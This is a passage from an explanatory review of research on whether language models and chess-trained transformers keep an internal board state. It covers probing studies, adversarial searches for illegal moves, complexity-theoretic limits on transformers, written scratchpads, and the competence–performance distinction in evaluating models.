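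The written list doesn't show what the model's activations contained. If probes had placed the bishop on g6 in that position, the model would have had the right information and failed to write it down. If they had placed it on e4 or f5, the encoded board would have been wrong. In either case, researchers would still need to edit the activations, as Karvonen did, to find out whether the model used that board to choose a move.

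Such tests require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their commercial models. The tests could show whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was using an internal board or looking back through the text. Reasoning models are harder to test because part of their record of the board may be in the text they write before answering, and a probe trained on the activations at a single point could miss it.

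## Unfamiliar and adversarial games

A network can play legal moves in nearly all ordinary games without learning the rules, because those games test only a small part of what the rules cover. Few human games contain three white queens or a king in the middle of the board, so illegal moves in such positions barely lower a network's average rate of legal moves.

*Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020), an early study of GPT-2, found that 0.35% of the model's bishop moves and 0.15% of its knight moves were illegal. The researchers took these low rates as clear evidence that the model could encode the board and the rules.

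*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) uses a simplified version of Connect Four to show that a model can make mostly legal moves without tracking the board. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Random guessing would do much worse in chess, where most pairs of squares do not make a legal move. But a common move such as ...Nf6 is legal in so many openings that a model can often play it legally without checking the position.

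How often a network chooses legal moves can also depend heavily on the positions it was trained on. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained three copies of a 25-million-parameter network on positions paired with the best move, then tested them on 600 positions from checkmate puzzles. The copy trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions chose legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the copy trained on positions from complete games between versions of Stockfish. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of positions, but the first copy was also trained on about 240 times as many, so the amount of data could explain much of it.

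### Two routes to the same state

Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that cover more than the next move. The first, compression, checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. In chess, for example, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 and 1.e4 d6 2.Nf3 e5 reach the same position.

The second, distinction, checks whether a model separates sequences that lead to different states. The difference may take several moves to appear. If White's king has gone to e2 and back to e1, White can no longer castle, but while other pieces stand between the king and both rooks, the legal next moves are the same as if the king had never moved.

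For two different states, let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first and illegal from the second. Let D be the set of continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence but not after the second. Then

distinction recall = |B ∩ D| / |B|

In the main tests, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. Distinction precision looks at the shortest continuations that the model accepts from one state but not another, and measures the share that really are valid from only one of the two. When two routes lead to the same state, the same continuations are valid after both, so the pair gets a compression score of zero if the model accepts any continuation after one route but not the other.

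Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They also tested two Othello networks from Li and colleagues' study, one trained on random games and one on championship games. The last two columns show how often the networks completed a route or game legally, first on their own and then when the researchers replaced 10% of their choices with random legal ones.

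| Network and training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Completed legally | With 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 35% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Taxi, shortest routes in varying traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Taxi, random routes | 50% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 65% | 27% | 100% | 5% |
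| Othello, random games | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

One objection to the compression score is that a network that predicts human moves may have good reason to expect different moves after two routes to the same position, because the route gives information about the players. A legal but unpopular move can then fall below the 1% threshold after one route and not the other. The detour test avoids this problem because it counts only illegal moves, and it still shows a large difference between the two Othello networks.

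The taxi network trained on random routes failed the compression test for half of the states, yet it completed 97% of routes legally even when random turns replaced half of its choices. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that its routes implied and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. The network's errors were therefore not just random slips in reading out an accurate map. *Large Language Models* (2024), an economics paper that discusses this work, warns researchers not to assume that a model's errors are noise around an accurate world model.

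### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity apply a stricter standard. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves at least one legal reply:

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s with W(s) ≠ ∅

Here m(s) is the model's chosen move after the sequence s, and W(s) is the set of legal moves. A sound model must avoid illegal moves, but it doesn't have to consider every legal one. The definition needs no probability threshold, and one counterexample shows that a model is not sound.

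To find counterexamples, they had their 24 networks of 86 million parameters play Black, always choosing the most probable move. Each network started from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games. In the strongest attack, the program playing White takes these steps on every turn:

1. It lists White's legal moves.
2. For each one, it computes the probability that the network would give to every illegal reply.
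3. It plays the move after which the most probable illegal reply has the highest probability.
4. The network replies. If the reply is illegal, the attack has succeeded, and otherwise the game continues.

In symbols, where M(b | sa) is the probability of reply b after White adds move a to the game s:

White's move = the legal move *a* with the largest max M(*b* | *sa*), taken over illegal replies *b*

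Suppose that after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6, the network would give the illegal reply ...Nf6 a probability of 30% if White played 3.Bb5+, and would give no illegal reply more than 2% after any other White move. White plays 3.Bb5+. If the network gives the legal reply ...c6 a probability of 40%, it plays ...c6 and makes no illegal move that turn.

None of the 24 networks was sound. The 12 trained on the largest collections had played legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on unseen games. This attack, or a variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, succeeded in more than 94% of games against eight of those 12. It succeeded less often against the other four, which had learned to predict the moves actually played in games from Stockfish or Lichess.

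These success rates also count cases in which the network wrongly predicted that the game was over. Against the network trained on the moves of 10 million random games, the strongest attack produced an illegal move in 45% of games and a false ending in 50%. A false ending breaks the rules, but it is only weak evidence that the network had lost track of the pieces.

### The network trained on 16 million human games

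The apparent exception was a network trained in the usual way on 16 million games from Lichess. From familiar openings, the strongest attack succeeded in only about 39% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that predicting good moves helped the network avoid illegal ones. It put most of its probability on a few sensible replies, which left little for illegal moves and kept the game close to positions in its training data.

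To test this, they began games with random legal moves instead, much as Walker and Lyons use random games in their benchmark. The table shows how often the network failed.

| How White chose its moves | Familiar opening | 20 random half-moves | 40 random half-moves | 60 random half-moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack | 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |
| Random legal moves | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
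| The network's own preferred moves | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |

The second row is the most useful for judging the explanation because White was not looking for errors. The failure rate still rose from 11% to 50%, so the network had trouble with unfamiliar games, not only with positions an opponent had selected. Karvonen found that random openings also make a chess network imitate weaker players, but that alone would not explain this result, since the weak players in the training data made legal moves.

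The 29% in the last row is weaker evidence about whether the network tracks the board. From familiar openings, the network made an illegal move in only 3% of these games and predicted a false ending in 21%. About 70% of its training games had ended before the rules required it, usually because a player resigned, so it may have been copying resignations. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may have done the same when it wrote "1-0".

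### Failures beyond the length of training games

No training game was longer than 150 half-moves, and many of the networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that length. One network was trained on the Lichess games to give every legal move equal probability, instead of predicting the move a person chose. It played legally 99.98% of the time on unseen games but failed in 91% of games against a random opponent. In their breakdown of errors, Balogh and Jelasity attribute only about 17 of those 91 percentage points to illegal moves and false endings. Most of the remaining failures probably came after 150 half-moves.

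They conclude that the networks don't use an abstract representation of the board that is independent of the game's length. But the networks' design could also explain the result. A GPT-2 network learns a separate set of numbers for each place in the text, and the numbers for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. These untrained numbers could spoil the output even if the network had represented the board correctly up to that point.

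Another 24 networks, which use the LLaMA design, support this explanation. LLaMA encodes places in the text differently, and some of these networks could predict legal moves after 150 half-moves. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the encoding is the reason. These networks were still not sound, however. From familiar openings, the strongest attack succeeded in 66% of games against the LLaMA network trained in the usual way on Lichess games, compared with 39% for its GPT-2 counterpart.

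### Unusual positions given as a FEN

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found much better rule-following in unusual positions. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions, each written in FEN and paired with Stockfish's best move. They first removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network was free to choose illegal moves.

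| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles and game positions | 100% |
| Puzzles of the kinds removed from training | 99.6% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% |
| Game positions with two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% |
| Artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% |

All four illegal moves in the unusual puzzles involved a pinned piece. The puzzles included 342 positions with a pin, so the network usually handled pins correctly.

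The Chess960 result is weaker than it looks. In this variant, the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order but the pawns are on their normal squares, so a move such as d2d4 is always legal on the first turn. The network chose a pawn move in 851 of the 959 starting positions. All 34 of its illegal moves came from the other 108 positions, an error rate of 31%. It may have been playing familiar knight moves from squares that now held other pieces, but the published counts don't show which illegal moves it chose.

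In complete games, 99.92% of the network's moves were legal in standard chess and 99.36% in Chess960. Its illegal-move rate was eight times as high in Chess960, even though Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides and the pieces had begun to leave the back rank. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, 95.96% of the network's moves were legal. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network learned more of the structure of chess than they would expect from statistical pattern matching. The unusual puzzles are better evidence for this than the Chess960 openings, because the network couldn't answer them by pushing a pawn.

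General-purpose models do much worse on unusual positions, even when they receive the FEN. Pleiss and colleagues report these illegal-move rates:

| Model | Known openings | After 20 random half-moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
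| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The GPT-5 figures use the UCI version of each answer, and the other figures use the PGN version. Claude's highest rate is partly due to long answers, which were cut off on 200 of the 500 boards with randomly placed pieces. Excluding the answers that were cut off, its rate on those boards was 54.3%.

Checks explain much of the rise in illegal moves. The player to move was in check on 54% of the randomly arranged boards but in 0.4% of the known openings. On the randomly arranged boards, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves 21.9% of the time when in check and 0.9% of the time otherwise. Unfamiliarity still mattered for weaker models. When the player was not in check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% in positions reached by random play to 51.7% on the randomly arranged boards.

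The artificial boards of Mészáros and colleagues were easier in this respect because Black had only a king, so White could never be in check or have a pinned piece. This difference makes the two studies hard to compare directly, but a network trained only on chess positions would probably read an odd FEN better than a general-purpose model that answers without reasoning.

Newer reasoning models can still fail when a task uses the rules in an unfamiliar way. *RetroChessBench* (2026) requires models to work backwards from a position to the moves that must have led to it. GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, failed five construction tasks on all four attempts, two of them with access to code. The researchers selected the tasks partly because models had failed them, so the result can't be used to estimate a general failure rate.

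### Typical games and worst cases

The results of Mészáros and colleagues are compatible with those of Balogh and Jelasity because the networks received different inputs. Mészáros and colleagues gave their network the current position as a FEN before every move, while Balogh and Jelasity gave theirs only the list of moves. A network could be good at applying the rules to any position it receives and still lose track of the pieces in a long, strange game.

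The studies also chose positions differently. Mészáros and colleagues measured how often a network fails in a sample of unusual positions, while the strongest attack searches for positions in which it fails. Such a search can often find errors that are rare in ordinary play. On unseen human games, the usual Lichess network made illegal moves 0.15% of the time. If errors at that rate were independent, about 6% of games in which the network made 40 moves would contain one. Under the same assumption, an opponent who could inspect the network's reply to each of 30 possible moves would find an illegal reply on 4.4% of turns and in 83% of games of that length.

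An attack can therefore succeed often against a network that follows the rules almost all the time. The network's failure rate from familiar openings was well below 83%, so its errors were probably concentrated in positions that the opponent could not easily reach from those openings. Running the same attack on the network of Mészáros and colleagues, with a new FEN on every turn, would show how much of the weakness comes from having to update the board.

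### Whether a failure refutes an internal board model

Illegal moves might seem to be stronger evidence of a missing world model in strange games, because the rules don't change. Pleiss and colleagues argue similarly about rule-following, and expect people who know the rules to become slower in unfamiliar positions but not less accurate. They cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for double checks, with error rates below 1% even in an unfamiliar notation. But that task was much simpler than finding a legal move on a random board, and the players could see the position.

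The argument can't apply to every failure, because people who clearly represent the position also make mistakes. Strong amateurs following games without a board misplace many pieces, and a grandmaster can overlook a check. A single illegal move does refute soundness, and with it the claim that a network has fully learned the rules, but it doesn't show which step failed.

Karvonen's edits are direct evidence that some chess networks use a board representation, and a failure in an extreme position does not refute it. The failures do limit how far such a representation can be trusted. The Lichess network fails in half of its games against a random opponent after a random opening, which is too often to be a rare worst case. The most plausible explanation is that the network has an incomplete model of the board, which works well in games like those in its training data and becomes unreliable as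 play moves away from them.

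## What network architecture and step-by-step reasoning can track

The transformer's design may partly explain the failures in long and unusual games. A transformer passes each token through the same number of layers, however long the game is. Each layer builds on the one below it, so the network can perform only as many dependent steps as it has layers before it produces the next token. Tracking a board seems to need a longer chain of steps, because the position after move 40 depends on the position after move 39, and so on back to the start.

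### Chess as a state-tracking problem

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove a formal version of this concern. They define state tracking as working out the state of the world after a sequence of updates. In their chess version, the input is a starting position and a list of moves in UCI notation, and the output is the final position, or an error if any move was illegal.

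Some state tracking is easy to do in parallel. To track a light switch that people flip many times, a network only has to find out whether the number of flips is odd or even, and it can count them all at once. Tracking swapped objects is harder because the order matters. Swapping balls 1 and 3 and then balls 3 and 5 gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, has two classes for this distinction:

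- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input. A gate can count, giving 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input adds only a fixed number of rounds.

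Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most researchers believe that some NC1 problems are not in TC0. The argument about chess then has four steps:

1. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.
2. David Barrington had proved in 1989 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1.
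3. Chess moves can reproduce every rearrangement of five pieces.
4. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore track every sequence of chess moves of every length from UCI notation.

For the third step, Merrill and colleagues put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To swap the rook with the queen on c8, Black plays a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8 and a6a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar sequences swap any other pair of black pieces, and a series of swaps can produce any rearrangement.

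After many swaps, a model has to work backwards to find out which piece is on a8. The piece came from a6, before that from c6, and before that from c8, where an earlier swap may have put it. Each look-up depends on the result of the last one, and each further swap can add three more look-ups. In PGN notation, by contrast, Black's most recent move beginning with R gives the rook's square directly. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that standard notation may make the problem easier, and their proof covers only UCI.

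### What the theorem implies for ordinary games

The theorem shows that any given transformer must fail on some sufficiently long sequence, but it doesn't specify the length, which could be far greater than that of any real game. The proof also omits draws by repetition. Because the four queens are identical, the swaps can end in only five different positions, so one of them must occur for the third time within ten swaps. Under normal rules, a player could then claim a draw.

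Ordinary games also need much shorter chains of look-ups. A network can shorten them further by doubling how far back it links in each round, connecting each move first to the same piece's previous move, then to its move two back, then four back. Five rounds are enough for a piece that has moved 20 times. Each round may take more than one layer, but large language models typically have dozens of layers.

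A player doesn't need to know the whole position to make a legal move. In the proof's position, a diagonal move from a8 is legal only if a queen stands there, so checking that move requires following all the swaps. A model could avoid this check by moving another piece whose identity is clear.

The theorem also covers only worst cases, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on typical inputs. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is probably hard on typical inputs too, since *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows that random sequences of them are hard on average, under an assumption slightly stronger than TC0 and NC1 being different. But typical chess games don't contain long series of swaps among five similar pieces, so we can't infer much about them from this result.

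Experiments suggest that transformers can have trouble even where the theorem doesn't apply. Merrill and colleagues trained networks on three problems with 60 possible states each, including a version of the five-object problem, and recorded how many layers a network needed to exceed 90% accuracy. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew longer, while a recurrent network, which updates a stored state after every input, needed only one.

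The transformers also needed more layers for longer sequences on a second problem, where order matters but a fixed-depth circuit is known to work. They may be unable to represent that solution, or training may fail to find it. So a transformer that loses track of a long sequence may not be running into the theorem's limit.

### Whether the assumption has been proved

The theorem depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which nobody appears to have proved as of early December 2026. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) said that the separation is widely believed but remains a fundamental open problem. *Ceiling of a Task* treated it as an assumption in September, as did *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) in November.

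AI systems did prove other major limits on computation in 2026. The best known result, VP ≠ VNP, shows that circuits built from addition and multiplication need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a function of a matrix (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). It concerns a different kind of circuit and doesn't settle whether TC0 equals NC1.

If the two classes turned out to be equal, this argument against transformers would fail. Even then, transformers might not be able to track chess perfectly, because they may be able to solve only some of the problems in TC0. The provable limits also depend on how researchers model the network. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists modeling choices that matter, including numerical precision, how the network encodes positions in the text, and whether it may write intermediate steps.

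### Shortcuts and two ways to combine swaps

A network can track state without applying updates one at a time. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), Liu, Ash and colleagues studied shortcuts, which are solutions that use far fewer layers than there are updates. They proved that for any system with a finite number of states, the number of layers needs to grow no faster than the logarithm of the sequence's length. For some systems, such as the light switch, a fixed number is enough. The shortcuts their networks learned often worked poorly on sequences unlike those in training.

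Suppose that balls A, B and C are in positions 1, 2 and 3, and someone swaps positions 1 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3. Following the swaps one at a time gives CBA, BCA, BAC and finally CAB. A shortcut works out the combined effect of the first two swaps and, at the same time, of the last two. Both pairs have the same effect:

- the ball in position 1 goes to position 3
- the ball in position 2 goes to position 1
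- the ball in position 3 goes to position 2

Applying this twice also gives CAB, in two rounds instead of four steps. Eight swaps would take three rounds, and 64 would take six.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that language models trained to combine rearrangements consistently learned one of two mechanisms. One resembles the method above and combines neighbouring groups of updates until a single result remains. The other first computes parity (whether the number of swaps is odd or even), then uses the grouping method to choose among the remaining possibilities. In the example, there are four swaps, an even number, so the result must be ABC, BCA or CAB. The model can rule out the other three arrangements without tracking where any ball goes.

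Both mechanisms can give correct answers in training, but they differed markedly in how well they worked on new sequences. Li, Guo and Andreas could also steer a model towards either mechanism by first training it on a different task, so the architecture alone didn't determine which one it learned.

Chess allows both kinds of method. A network could combine f1b5 and b5a4 to conclude that whatever stood on f1 now stands on a4, without following the moves in between. It could also use facts similar to parity. A bishop always stays on squares of one colour, and a knight moves to a square of the opposite colour every time. These facts rule out about half the squares but don't locate the piece, so a network that relied on them too heavily could still place a bishop on b5 when it stood on a4.

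### Testing transformers and recurrent networks on 10 million games

Walker and Lyons test how much these limits matter in chess with their benchmark, *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*. They trained networks on 10 million human Lichess games in UCI notation, the form the theorem covers. After every half-move, each network predicted all 75 labels that describe the position and was corrected on each one during training.

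The researchers compared a transformer with three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet). They tried 108 combinations of training settings for each network at each of four sizes. The table shows how often the transformer and Mamba-3 got all 75 labels right.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Human games | Random games cut to the same lengths | Full random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
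| Transformer | 1 | 3.1 million | 26.7% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| Mamba-3 | 1 | 3.3 million | 52.0% | 26.5% | 5.7% |
| Transformer | 2 | 7.8 million | 74.4% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| Mamba-3 | 2 | 8.7 million | 98.1% | 81.6% | 33.3% |
| Transformer | 4 | 18.1 million | 99.86% | 92.5% | 59.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 4 | 21.0 million | 99.94% | 97.5% | 68.8% |
| Transformer | 6 | 36.7 million | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| Mamba-3 | 6 | 43.3 million | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |

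The transformer was most clearly behind at the two smallest sizes, where all three recurrent networks did much better. At the largest size, accuracy across the four networks was 99.95% to 99.99% on human games and 96.60% to 99.03% on random games of the same lengths. The transformer did better than SLiCE on those random games. The larger networks had both more layers and more parameters, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from depth.

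Only 17% of the test positions from human games followed a sequence of moves that had occurred in training, and the largest networks were still 99.93% to 99.98% accurate on the rest, so memorised games can't explain their scores. The networks scored lower on random games even though every individual move in them had appeared somewhere in the training data, because they had to apply familiar moves to unfamiliar positions.

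Small error rates per position add up over a game. The largest transformer tracked 99.6% of human games without error, but only 76.6% of random games of the same lengths. Mamba-3 tracked 89.4% of the random games without error.

### Why accuracy collapses in longer games

The human test games averaged 69 half-moves, and the full random games averaged 328. At the largest size, accuracy on the full random games ranged from 61% to 81%. The transformer's accuracy fell as the games went on, from 99.99% of positions in the first 20 half-moves to 80% around half-move 170, 38% around half-move 330 and almost zero around half-move 410.

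A fixed number of layers can't be the whole explanation, because the recurrent networks failed too. Around half-move 510, none of the four networks got any position completely right. The transformer still had about 93% of its labels right, or about five errors per position, while the recurrent networks made two or three.

Many of the errors were in the move counters. These count the moves in the game and the half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and they don't affect which moves are legal. Human games seldom last 200 moves, so the networks had probably had little practice with such high numbers. Leaving out the counters gives a score for the board state as defined here:

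| Largest version of each network | All 75 labels right | Right apart from the counters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.9% | 81.1% |
| SLiCE | 73.5% | 84.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 61.2% | 87.4% |
| Mamba-3 | 81.1% | 92.0% |

Gated DeltaNet rises from last place to second, and the transformer falls to last. So even at the largest size, the recurrent networks track the features that determine legality better than the transformer does on long, unfamiliar games.

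Walker and Lyons also tested simpler versions of the recurrent networks. These versions can combine information in fewer ways when they update their state. Merrill and colleagues had proved that some designs of this kind, including the original Mamba, have much the same limits as transformers despite being recurrent. On random games cut to human lengths, the simpler version of SLiCE scored 5 to 22 percentage points lower than the full version, and Mamba-2 scored 3 to 13 points lower than Mamba-3. Fewer parameters can't fully explain the simpler SLiCE's lower scores, because the full version with 18.6 million parameters beat the simpler one with 27.2 million.

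These differences fit the theory, but the results for Gated DeltaNet were mixed. Its simpler version was up to 8 points worse at the smaller sizes and very slightly better at the largest. A more powerful state update seems to help most in small networks.

### Writing the board down

A model that writes intermediate steps can exceed the limit set by its depth. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass through the layers can start from the result of the last one. With L layers and T written tokens, the model can carry out up to about L × T dependent steps.

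Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer can track any system with a finite number of states, including rearrangements of five objects, if the number of reasoning steps it writes grows in proportion to the input's length. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the length, the steps add only slightly to what the transformer can compute.

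In chess, a model can write the new position after every half-move. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bb5+ c6 4.Ba4, it only has to change two rows of the FEN to record White's last move:

| Row | Before 4.Ba4 | After 4.Ba4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | `1B2p3` | `4p3` |
| Fourth | `4P3` | `B3P3` |

This update takes as much work at move 40 as at move 4, so a network with a fixed number of layers can learn to do it. A FEN has roughly 60 characters, so writing one after each of 75 half-moves takes fewer than 5,000 characters. Recurrent layers might reduce this writing. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* argues that they do in models that combine them with attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back through the text.

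Written steps can also help a model check a move. Before answering 3.Bb5+ with ...Nf6, it could write down that its king is on e8, that the bishop on b5 attacks it through c6 and d7, and that a knight on f6 blocks neither square. It would then have to reject the move. This check is useful even when the prompt already gives the position.

### How written boards go wrong

A written board helps only if it is accurate. If a model copies the fifth row above without removing the bishop, its board has white bishops on both b5 and a4, and every later board copied from it will repeat the error. The model may then play the illegal move b5c6. One of Modenbach's chat models made this kind of mistake when it listed a single bishop on two squares the bishop had already left.

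If copying errors are independent, they add up over a game just as illegal moves do:

| Updates that are correct | Chance of a correct board after 75 half-moves |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 93% |
| 99% | 47% |
| 95% | 2% |

A model can use the game record to detect its own mistakes. Suppose it mistakenly left the bishop on b5, and the next White move in the record is a4b3. Because a4 is empty on the model's board, there must be an error, and the model could go back to find it. A model that applies the next move without checking would carry the error forward.

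Models can still lose track of the board when they write out their reasoning. Doubao-Seed-1.6's loop of knight moves in *ChessArena* occurred in its written reasoning, and GPT-5 overlooked the knight on f6 while explaining a position in *ChessQA*.

Training can make a model much more reliable at updating a position over a few moves. Queen, which was trained on exactly this kind of question, located pieces almost perfectly after up to eight further moves. This test is still much easier than following a whole game from the start.

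Training on final answers alone may not teach a model to track a board in writing. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* argues that rewarding correct answers can teach transformers to reason in steps, but only with the right training data. A chess model rewarded for legal moves might learn to write out the board, or it might learn to choose moves that are usually legal without tracking anything.

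### How much each cause contributes

Architecture probably explains few illegal moves in games of ordinary length. The six-layer transformer reconstructed 99.96% of positions in human games from UCI moves, and general-purpose language models are far larger. Unlike those models, it was given the correct position after every half-move during training. But Karvonen's networks, trained only to predict the next character, also learned to represent almost the whole board. Depth matters more in very small networks and in games much longer than people normally play.

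Training explains more of the errors than architecture does. The same six-layer transformer got 0.04% of positions wrong in human games and 2.6% in random games of the same lengths, about 65 times as many. Since neither the architecture nor the length of the games changed, the difference must come from how well training had prepared the network for the positions. The effect of training also depends on architecture. A two-layer network's accuracy fell by 35 percentage points between human and random games, so the larger network learned something from human games that carried over better to random ones.

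The effect of lacking a written board is harder to measure, because most comparisons of models with and without reasoning supply the position. When Pleiss and colleagues gave GPT-5 more room to reason, its illegal-move rate after random openings fell from 21% to zero. But the prompt included the position as a FEN, so the improvement must have come from reading the position more carefully or checking the rules.

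In *ChessArena*'s blindfold test, which does require updating the board, even o3 failed on 13% of its choices, compared with 2% when it had a FEN. An accurate board would therefore have prevented most of its failures in that test. When reasoning models have to follow a game by themselves, their illegal moves are more likely to come from errors in the board they reconstruct than from having too few layers.

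## Judging competence where errors are costly

An illegal move can lose a chess player at most one game. When a language model edits company records or summarises a patient's history, a similar error, such as relying on a fact that has since changed, can do real harm. Few of the numbers from chess apply to such work, but in both cases evaluators must decide what a model's successes and failures show about its abilities.

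### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when it has to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers make mistakes. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, mainly programs that classify images.

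Babies may drop their toys because they have poor motor control, not because they know nothing about gravity. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, so they apparently expected unsupported objects to fall. Chimpanzees might also fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which suggests that the vocal tract is not the only obstacle.

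The distinction helps us avoid treating a failure as proof of incapacity, since GPT-4o looked unable to play chess until it got a better prompt. It also helps us avoid treating fluent performance as proof of understanding, since Kimi K2 looked capable until its games moved beyond familiar openings.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits (for example, by asking them to play blindfold chess), or adapting the task to each. But adapting the task can go too far, because a model's defenders can always blame the latest failure on the prompt. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know how it performs under the conditions in which they will use it. Competence that a test doesn't reveal still matters when deciding how to fix a failure, and when assessing dangerous abilities, because a user may find a prompt that the evaluators missed.

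### Exams designed for people

People learn the rules of chess before they become good at it, so a teacher rarely needs to check whether a strong player knows how bishops move. Language models don't necessarily learn in that order. Claude Fable 5.2 is rated far above GPT-5.2 on the Lichess scale, but in the few games it played, a larger share of its first attempts at moves were illegal. Evaluators therefore need to test the basics even when a model does well at harder tasks.

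Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a general argument of this kind. Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to find the error. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F the set of interpretations that people might have. A good exam is a small set of questions S for which

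if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the exam questions correctly must understand the concept. But a model may interpret the concept in a way no person would, and could pass the exam without understanding it. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

To measure it, the researchers had seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even for concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% when asked to edit one. They misjudged about 28% of the examples they were asked to recognise. The published failure rate for that task is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate, so that guessing would give a failure rate of 100%.

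A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. It also criticises the researchers for doubling the rate for recognising examples, but then halves the other two rates as well. The researchers hadn't doubled those, so they remain at 40%.

The lack of a human comparison is a more serious problem. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but these don't show how often people would fail the whole test.

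They also made the exam harder by requiring correct answers about examples as well as a correct definition. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to get all ten further questions right. That is a strict standard, since someone with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

Another of their tests doesn't depend on assumptions about people. A model produced either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged its own answer in a separate conversation. Models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average, from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A model that consistently applied one interpretation of a concept, even a wrong one, would not contradict itself. The low rate for o3-mini suggests that reasoning before answering may help.

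### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

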